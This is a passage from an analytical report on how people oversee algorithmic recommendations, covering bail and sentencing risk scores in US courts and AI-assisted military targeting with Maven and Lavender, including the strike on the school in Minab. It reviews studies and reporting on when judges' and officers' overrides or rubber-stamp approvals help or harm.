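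In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges set no money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges could override this but had to give a reason. In a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) stress that the effects of such tools depend on how judges use them. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise studies of bail scores, which found that the scores reduced incarceration much less than reformers had hoped or not at all, largely because judges differed widely in how far they followed the advice.

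Kentucky's recommendations still affected what judges did. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates their effect from that of the risk scores. Judges already had the scores before the recommendations began in June 2011, so in most cases the recommendation added no new information about risk. But decisions without money bail became about 50% more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants, compared with the trend for high-risk ones. Part of this increase occurred because the new law also made judges consider the scores, which a few had been ignoring. After allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

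Albright's explanation is that recommendations can shield judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the judge can point to the recommendation. This gives officials a reason to follow advice whether or not it is right. Albright doesn't classify overrides as good or bad, so the study can't show whether judges should have followed the recommendations more often.

### How judges compared with the algorithm at the same release rate

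*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

A simple count of how released defendants behaved would be unfair to lenient judges, who take more risks. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of those 80 miss court or are arrested again. The algorithm could also release 80 people by choosing those with the lowest scores. If 12 of them would get into trouble, the judge has a misconduct rate of 20% and the algorithm one of 15%. For judge $j$, the measure is

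$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)},$$

where $M_j$ is the misconduct rate among the people the judge released and $M_{s(j)}$ is the rate the algorithm would have had if it had released the same share. A positive number means that the judge's departures from the algorithm's ranking did harm on average. The method assesses each judge's overrides as a whole and doesn't identify individual bad ones.

The judge detained some of the defendants included in $M_{s(j)}$, so their outcomes are unseen. But the court assigned cases almost at random, so all the judges saw similar groups of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and their results show how that whole group behaves. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers plotted judges' misconduct rates against their release rates and extended the line to a release rate of 100%.

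An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though that figure is less precise. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points.

These results depend heavily on the random assignment. Without it, the data would be consistent with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse. A more cautious version of the method that still uses the random assignment gives a share of at least 87%.

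The misconduct rate was 15.9% among the defendants whom judges released, and the researchers estimate that it would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. Even at that lower rate, more defendants would have committed misconduct. Judges released only 83% of defendants, so about 13 of every 100 who came to court were released and committed misconduct. Releasing everyone would have raised that number to nearly 15 and freed about 1,950 more people a year.

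### What the better judges did differently

About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm, and they overrode it no less often than the other judges. Experience, sex, race, political party and a law degree didn't predict which judges would beat the algorithm. The only background that did was police work, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to beat it.

The better and weaker judges used the facts in the risk score in much the same way but differed in how they used everything else. The weaker judges were tougher on defendants who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, though these were weak signs of risk. They gave too little weight to warnings from court staff, such as those about threats to a victim. They set money bail more often, while the better judges more often ordered supervision or conditions related to drugs and alcohol. In a survey,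 the better judges rated mental health, addiction and a defendant's finances as more important, and the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, usually someone a different judge had released, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over their next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed after such cases.

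Judges in this court had little chance to learn anything new at the hearing. They usually decided beforehand from a written report, and the hearing itself was a video call of less than five minutes in which they rarely asked the defendant a question. The screeners in Allegheny had a conversation with the caller and a separate set of records. This extra information may explain much of the difference between the two settings, though nobody has tested it.

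The city could not easily give discretion only to its best judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably. The researchers' "better" group includes everyone whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. But judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so skill seems to account for some of the difference between judges.

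More public pressure doesn't appear to help. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Misconduct rates barely changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior. These findings fit Albright's account of blame.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

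The judges in that city always saw the score, so the study can't show whether it improved their decisions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues tested this in Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). In a randomly chosen half of cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score, with a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the defendant without it.

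Random assignment also gets round the problem of unseen outcomes. Let $N$ be the number of defendants in a group who would behave well if released without bail. Of those the judge does release, $B$ behave well and $R$ do not. The judge's mistakes are the well-behaved people who had to pay bail and the released people who got into trouble:

$$(N - B) + R.$$

Nobody knows $N$, but the researchers can observe everything else. $N$ should be about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when they subtract one group's mistakes from the other's.

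The published counts imply the following:

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision differed from the recommendation | 30% | 24% |
| Judge required bail when the tool recommended release | 15% | 11% |
| Judge released when the tool recommended bail | 57% | 48% |

Seeing the score moved the judge's decisions slightly towards the tool's recommendations but did not change the judge's error rate. The tool alone would have done worse than the judge, whether or not the judge saw the score. It recommended bail too often for people who would have behaved well. The data were interim results from one county. A large language model that the researchers tested in 2024 also did worse than the judge, but that result is weak evidence about current models.

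This seems to contradict the finding that most judges did worse than an algorithm. That may be partly because the two studies measure different things. Angelova and colleagues let the algorithm rank defendants but hold the release rate fixed, so a badly placed cut-off can't count against it. The Wisconsin trial tests the recommendation as the county issued it, including its cut-off. A tool can rank people fairly well and still give bad advice because its cut-off was set too low. In that case, a judge who often overrides it is correcting a policy choice, and an agency could get the same improvement by moving the cut-off.

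Later research hasn't found larger benefits. In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They also find little evidence on when overrides improve decisions.

### Aims the score leaves out

All these comparisons measure the quality of a decision by how accurately it predicts behaviour. But an official may override a score because some other aim matters more. A judge might accept a higher risk of reoffending to keep a teenager out of prison, which would count as a mistake in a test of accuracy.

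Virginia introduced risk scores for felony sentencing in the early 2000s to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of jail. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared eligible and ineligible offenders before and after the change, and people just above and just below the score at which the recommendation changed. Those just below it got sentences about 23% shorter than those just above it, so the scores did influence judges. But fewer than half of the people whom the tool recommended for an alternative to jail got one. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not fall, and there was no reliable drop in reoffending.

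The main pattern in the overrides was leniency towards the young. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so young defendants had high scores. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they consider young people less to blame. The researchers simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation:

| Change for young defendants, relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had always complied |
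|---|---|---|
| Probability of incarceration | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict compliance with the algorithm would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants. Whether the judges' overrides were bad depends on how much each of those results matters, which a risk score can't measure. The study therefore doesn't report what share of judges did worse than the algorithm.

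Judges may also have used the scores in ways the state had not intended. A separate score for sex offenders could only justify longer sentences, yet sex offenders' sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges from political attack when they wanted to be lenient, much as Albright suggests for Kentucky.

The objection is weaker for bail. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. To account for the possibility that judges care about some kinds of misconduct more than others, the researchers weighted each kind by its cost to society, and 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. They also repeated the analysis separately by defendants' race, age and education and by the seriousness of the charge. In each group, at least 74% of judges did worse, so a special concern for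 young defendants, for example, can't explain the result.

Those tests do not measure all of a judge's aims. A judge who releases a single parent despite a high score, to keep a child out of care, would look like a poor predictor. Angelova and colleagues accept that hidden aims could account for some of the poor performance, although judges who acted on them would still be failing to do the job the law gives them. But it is hard to think of a legitimate aim that would make a judge detain more people for a few shifts after hearing about a crime someone else committed.

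Allegheny County never meant the score alone to determine whether a call is investigated. Screeners also have to consider whether there has been a recent investigation and how many cases the agency can handle. A screener who closes a high-scoring call may therefore agree with the prediction but have a good reason not to send an investigator.

### Racial gaps

Kentucky judges interpreted the same risk score differently depending on the defendant's race. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Albright, which found that the gap in incarceration between Black and white defendants grew after the 2011 reform. Judges in whiter counties followed the lenient recommendations more often, and judges overrode them more often when the defendant was Black. Megan Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for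 Black ones.

In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the scores changed racial gaps across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentences for Black defendants. The gap grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient towards a white defendant with a high score than towards a Black defendant with the same score. Allegheny's screeners showed no such pattern, and after the tool arrived they investigated slightly fewer calls about Black children and slightly more about white children.

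Overrides can also narrow racial gaps in release rates. Angelova and colleagues compared release rates for white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. About a third of the judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm would have had. These judges also tended to predict misconduct better, so there was no sign of a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Even the more accurate judges did not close the gap completely.

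## Military targeting: AI-assisted strikes in Somalia and Gaza

An officer who approves an air strike on the wrong person may never find out, especially if nobody from the attacking force visits the site. Armed forces also keep most of their targeting records secret. The evidence on how well people supervise AI in targeting therefore comes mainly from outside counts of the dead, interviews with anonymous officers and experiments with volunteers.

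### From a possible target to an approved strike

Soldiers call the sequence of steps in an attack the kill chain. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* describes it as running from detection to an assessment of the outcome. A common version has six steps:

| Step | What people have to settle | Example of software |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Is there a possible target? | Computer vision marks vehicles and people in drone video |
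| Fix | Where and what is it? | A single screen combines drone, radar and satellite data |
| Track | Where is it going? | An alert tells officers when a marked person gets home |
| Target | Is an attack lawful, and with which weapon? | A program suggests options to the commander |
| Engage | Should the strike go ahead now? | – |
| Assess | Who and what did it hit? | – |

A commander who approves a strike has to judge whether the target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Task & Purpose, an American military news site, reports that US military leaders have repeatedly promised to leave the final decision to humans. But software may already have selected the vehicle or person on the commander's screen. A person wrongly marked as a target still comes up for approval, so a careful check could save them, whereas a recruiter never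 sees a good applicant whom a filter has removed.

Software also reduces the number of people who look at the evidence. The Maven Smart System, which US forces used extensively against Iran in 2026, combines intelligence from many sources for commanders. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that an American army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match an Iraq War targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 support staff.

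The system grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained algorithms to recognise objects in drone footage. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the software's use in October 2019, when US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat told the broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim, then opened a second review whose results it never released.

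Maven prevented an error of omission here by detecting a vehicle that the human observers had overlooked. But someone still had to establish who was inside, and software that recognises vehicles can't tell farm workers from fighters. If Barakat's account is right, better detection gave the commander another opportunity to make a mistake.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

The US military also introduced Maven at an airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. American forces there were attacking al-Shabaab, an armed group that controls large parts of the country. Shabibi compared the two years before Maven's introduction with the two years after, using records from Airwars, a group that has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. The Intercept published the analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI,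 Civilian Deaths Rose*, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises its figures. The last row of the table is calculated from the first two.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
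| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19 or so.

The change in risk per strike is also uncertain. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, a difference this large between the two rates would appear by chance roughly one time in four, even if the risk per strike had not changed.

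The rules changed at almost the same time, which is the bigger difficulty. In March 2017, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before then, US forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) describes how the Pentagon relaxed that standard and let lower-ranking commanders authorise strikes. Shabibi adds that the military began using private contractors more.

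Strikes were already increasing before Maven arrived. New America, a think tank, counted 13 strikes and raids in 2016, 38 in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 55 in 2019 as of October (Defense One, 2019). The steepest rise came in 2017, when US forces in Somalia had Maven only in December. Shabibi's "before" period also mixes about fifteen months under the strict rules with about nine under the looser ones. Comparing only the nine months under the looser rules with the years after Maven would be fairer, but those months contain at most a few dozen strikes.

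Maven may still have contributed. It was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks, so it could have caused some of the additional strikes. If so, adjusting for the number of strikes would leave out part of the harm that the software caused. But the early software may have been too inaccurate to influence many decisions. Manson reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10%. They may have done better in Somalia, because their developers had first trained them on thousands of hours of footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars.

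The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi accepts that this makes it nearly impossible to establish the software's role in civilian deaths. He concludes only that there is no evidence for the claim by advocates of military AI that Maven made strikes more accurate or less harmful. The figures support that conclusion but can't rule out a benefit, because looser rules might have produced even more deaths per strike without Maven.

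### What the US military says about its strikes

Shabibi's article includes no response from the Pentagon. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

US Africa Command, which carries out the strikes in Somalia, has long disputed outside counts of the dead. In March 2019, it said that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. It later acknowledged that a strike in April 2018 had killed a woman and a child. In February 2020, when Africa Command still accepted only those two civilian casualties, The Intercept obtained internal documents showing that in the first half of 2019 alone, the command had tracked seven reports of attacks that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians.

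The people who approved the strikes had a much higher error rate if Airwars' minimum of 79 deaths is correct than if the acknowledged count of two is correct. A command that believes the lower figure has little reason to give reviewers more time or better information.

The true number of civilian deaths is hard to establish. In The Star's *Civilians pay with their lives in US secret war in Somalia* (2019), Amnesty International wrote that the US was clearly not investigating on the ground after its strikes, and that US Africa Command (AFRICOM) repeatedly classified as militants people whom Amnesty considered civilians. Outside monitors probably miss deaths too, because witnesses live in areas where al-Shabaab bans smartphones and treats anyone who talks to foreigners as a spy. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* reports that the command now accepts responsibility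 only when a preponderance of evidence supports it. AFRICOM has also revised some earlier findings and acknowledged harm it had first denied.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, described a system that the Israeli army used to find people to kill in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets told him that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking ones. They said the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

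According to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. About two weeks into the war, the army then approved the use of Lavender's lists without requiring officers to check why the system had marked someone or to look at the raw intelligence.

One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to confirm that the target was male. The check assumed that the armed groups had no women in their military wings, so any woman on the list had to be a mistake. A source told +972 that the human reviewers often served only as a "rubber stamp".

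Such a check can catch only women marked by mistake. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people and 100 of them are not militants. If 10 of those 100 are women, the officer removes them and approves the other 90, who might include a man with the same name as a fighter. The check still passes the break-even test for overrides, because it corrects 10 errors and overturns no correct recommendations, but it leaves 90 errors in place. If 10% of all 37,000 marked people were errors, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked, and this check could have protected only the women among them.

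The size of the list helps explain the short reviews. At 20 seconds each, ten officers could get through 37,000 names in about 21 hours. If they spent an hour on each name, they would need about a year of ten-hour days.

The army's test of the sample was a form of systemic oversight and a sensible step before using any such system. But someone still has to examine each case to find out which people the software is wrong about, because a sample shows only how often it is wrong. A lender can accept a known error rate and cover its losses with profits from other loans, but an army can't make up for killing the wrong person by getting other decisions right. The 90% figure also measured affiliation with Hamas, which is a looser test than whether the law allows an army to attack someone as a fighter.

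Correctly identifying a target is also not enough to decide whether a strike should go ahead. According to The Conversation's summary of a +972 report, another system, Where's Daddy?, tracked the people Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they returned home, often to their families. An officer who checks only the target's sex does not find out who else is in the house.

### The Israeli military's denial and a later dispute

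The Israeli military denied that it uses an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said that its directives require an analyst to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the conditions of international law.

The two accounts conflict over what Lavender does. They conflict less than it seems over how officers reviewed its output, because the military describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. Similarly, many advisers in Polish job centres hardly used their formal power to override the system. Neither side has published records showing how long reviews took. The officers knew the work first-hand, but six anonymous sources can't show how common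 the 20-second check was, and the military has an obvious interest in denying it.

In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues call early reports that officers had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. They base this on a December 2024 Washington Post investigation.

If they are right, the most important human decision came before any individual review. A commander who accepts targets at a lower level of confidence gets a longer list with more errors, whether officers then spend 20 seconds or 20 minutes on each name. Responsibility would also be easier to trace, because it would lie with the commanders who set the threshold. But a low threshold and hurried review can occur together, because an army that has decided to tolerate a certain rate of error has little reason to check each case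 carefully.

For the same reason, automation bias may be the wrong name for what the officers described. When people are ordered to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues treat this as a failure of the organisation. An officer can follow a policy of accepting the list without overestimating the list's accuracy.

### An aircraft-spotting experiment in nine countries

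Armed forces have made mistakes both by trusting automation and by ignoring it. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to a practice of defaulting to automatic settings. In 1988, the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

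Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, to find out who is most likely to rely on AI in such a task. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

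In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested, and whether the advice was right. The advice was therefore right only about half the time, regardless of how the adviser was described.

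People changed their answers after 23% of the recommendations. For AI advice, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI. For each measure, the table gives the estimated rate at the lowest score, the peak rate, and the rate at the highest score.

| Measure of AI background | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, such as reading about AI in the news | 19% | 29% | 22% |
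| Knowledge, from two quiz questions | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience of programming or using AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. People who know nothing about AI distrust it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot use it more appropriately. There is little evidence that the last group knows a lot about AI, since only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

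The curve also measures how often people changed their answers, not how often they were wrong to change them. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from an algorithm that has supposedly passed extensive tests, so a higher rate of switching need not be automation bias.

A smaller result is more relevant to the quality of review. Among people who had done badly in practice, those who knew more about AI tended to choose better when to accept its corrections. About half of the relevant changes were right among those with the least AI background, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. Since the advice was right half the time, people accepting it at random would also be right about 50% of the time.

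### Would trained officers do better?

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a reasonable stand-in for military personnel. Fairly junior staff identify aircraft, and the researchers saw no reason to think these staff would do this differently from anyone else. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin later tested that assumption by comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 participants from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

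The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. In the easier rounds where an AI gave advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public.

That comparison probably understates the difference. Wrong advice can mislead only someone who started with the right answer, and the cadets usually did. If both groups were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, cadets who started with the right answer abandoned it after wrong advice about 10% of the time, and members of the public did so about 35% of the time.

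Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure seems to be a mistake. The cadets did about 520 of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in about 260. The researchers count 229 of those 260 as rejections because the cadet didn't change the answer. But the cadets got about three-quarters of aircraft right, so they would already have agreed with most of the correct advice and had nothing to change. When correct advice contradicted them, they may have rejected it about half the time, though that is a rough estimate from small numbers.

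It is also unclear whether military training made the cadets more careful. They knew more about AI than the public did, and they took the survey in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. However, the cadets' advantage remained after adjustment for AI background, practice scores, age and sex. They also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while that description made almost no difference to comparable members of the public. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible, although the cadets could not tell from the description whether the advice was right.

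The cadets were students who received a little course credit for a 12-minute survey. None of them had to approve dozens of targets a day, answer to a commander who wanted more strikes, or work for months with software that was right nine times out of ten. The experiment also couldn't test errors of omission, because participants had no chance to correct a problem the AI hadn't flagged.

Most importantly, the cadets could check the AI's advice against the picture of the aircraft, which in the easier rounds always showed enough to find the right answer. The officers who described Lavender said the army did not require them to look at the intelligence behind a name, and they could not tell from a man's sex whether he was a fighter.

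## Military targeting: the strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles destroyed a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military had the building on file as part of a naval base. Commercial satellite images would have been enough to catch the error, whereas the officers who described Lavender had almost nothing to check a name against.

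Satellite images, videos of the attack and the names of the dead are public. Almost everything known about decisions inside the US military comes from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, when O'Connor (2026) reviewed the case in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

### A naval base that became a school

The school building once stood inside a base of the naval arm of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between the building and the base, according to satellite images analyzed by The New York Times (2026). The images also show that watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened, the walls were painted blue and pink, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. Military Times noted that the school had its own website.

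The boundary between the school and the base may not have been clear. Associated Press reporters, whose investigation Airwars has archived, concluded from satellite images that the school lay within the same walled compound as the base. A teachers' union representative told them that it was one of more than 30 schools for children from families close to the Guard or other state institutions. An analyst might therefore have had some reason to link the building to the base, although the children were civilians whatever their parents did.

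The US military keeps its records of possible targets in a database run by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. Each site has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its record current, a person familiar with the process said in *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

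Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation said intelligence analysts had noticed changes at the Minab site, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a September Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times. One analyst recorded the changes in 2019, in a system with no link to the main target database. The Decoder adds that people reviewed the building several times without correcting its record. The record was therefore wrong for years before anyone was under time pressure.

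### Preparing for the first day

In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, which planners hoped would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The attack hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that the order left staff less time to finalise the targets.

Staff could not update every record in time. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises a CNN report that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Staff updated mobile and more threatening sites first and left fixed ones until last. That order makes sense if the aim is to hit the enemy, since targets such as missile launchers move, but it can leave records out of date when a building's use changes.

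The databases contained warnings that some records were out of date and needed another check. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, CNN's Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". A Bulgarian summary of CNN's findings, *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, adds that a senior officer had to approve adding a site to the strike list. If so, someone with authority chose to go ahead, though nobody has said publicly who.

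Staff assembled the target lists with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that now combines more than 150 sources of data. US forces had used an early version in Somalia. According to the Los Angeles Times, staff in past conflicts had needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and assess how each fitted the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. The Minab site still had its old military label when it was entered into the system, which listed it as a recommended target for the first day.

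Specialists in protecting civilians might have asked what the building was currently used for. They map the civilian surroundings of a target, estimate who is likely to be there and propose ways to attack that put them at less risk. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the teams of these specialists by roughly 90%. The team at Central Command, the headquarters that runs US operations in the Middle East, went from ten people to one. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that the command later refilled a few posts to help with the Iran campaign.

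The officials told Bloomberg that none of these specialists had reviewed the Minab site, and blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews were not compulsory but had become routine in recent years. If each review takes an hour, 1,000 sites would take one specialist 100 ten-hour days, and a team of ten would need ten days. The old team could not have checked the whole list in the last days before the war, but it could have checked the sites closest to homes, clinics and schools. Nobody knows whether it would have spotted the school in Minab.

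Legal advisers and a senior commander, usually a three-star officer, normally review a target before a strike. Military doctrine also provides for target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command ordered it.

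### The strike and the number of dead

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. A teacher in the yard said the first explosion came at about 11:16 a.m., while the local governor said it came at about 10:45. The war had begun earlier that morning, and the school had just told parents to collect their children. Many parents later said the attack came half an hour or less after the first notice.

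Counts of the dead differ. Airwars (2026) identified at least 157 people by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, in a record it last updated in October. In April, the Minab prosecutor replaced an earlier total of 168 with 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a fetus. In July, CNN was still quoting Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 adults. Some reports give 168 as the total and others as the number of children, which may explain part of the gap. In March, Michigan Public (2026) quoted a US official as saying that at least 165 civilians were killed. The lower counts are probably the most reliable, because they rest on lists of names.

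The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. By 11 March, the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In July, he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

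### Bad records or too much trust in software?

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published in Semafor in March, cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They said analysts had failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite images and had missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. The base was a "deliberate" target, one that planners choose in advance, and had probably been on an American list for years. The military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argued that AI was unlikely to have made this mistake, because even an internet search would have turned up the school.

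Officials who spoke to The New York Times that month also thought new technology was an unlikely cause. They said the DIA's data had labelled the building a military target, and that officers at Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from that data.

The officials in Bloomberg's September report agreed that the intelligence was out of date but added that some staff at Central Command had relied too much on the AI in Maven. They said this was one of several failures, along with the rushed schedule and the cuts to civilian protection. The Los Angeles Times reports that Palantir denied that it was responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting errors in the intelligence, and said there was no evidence that its software had caused the mistake.

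These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Everyone agrees that people created the wrong label and failed to correct it. Palantir could be right that Maven worked as designed, even if staff expected too much of it. The accounts differ on why nobody caught the error in the last days before the strike. Bloomberg's sources seem better placed to explain this because they took part in the investigation, whereas Semafor published its article before investigators submitted their report in April. But a Pentagon official may prefer to blame a contractor's software, and Palantir has a $1.3 billion contract to protect.

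Maven's record at recognising objects does not help settle the question. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Those figures matter when software picks out vehicles in drone video, but in Minab the military already had a location and an incorrect label for it.

The reported reliance on Maven resembles an error of omission. The Los Angeles Times reports that some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not know why. If Maven gave no warning, these staff would have assumed the record was sound. The students in Skitka's flight simulator made a similar mistake when their computer aid failed to announce an event. But that aid was supposed to announce events, whereas Palantir says Maven was not supposed to find faults in the intelligence. Two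 people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts said staff often form their own ideas of what such a tool does, which may differ from the contract.

CNN's reporting complicates this explanation. If the databases flagged records as old and commanders went ahead anyway, the commanders accepted a risk rather than overlooking the problem for lack of a warning. Both accounts could still be true of different people, since a commander may have bypassed a warning that a staff officer further down the line, who trusted Maven, never saw. The warnings may also have covered so many records that they gave little help in finding the wrong ones.

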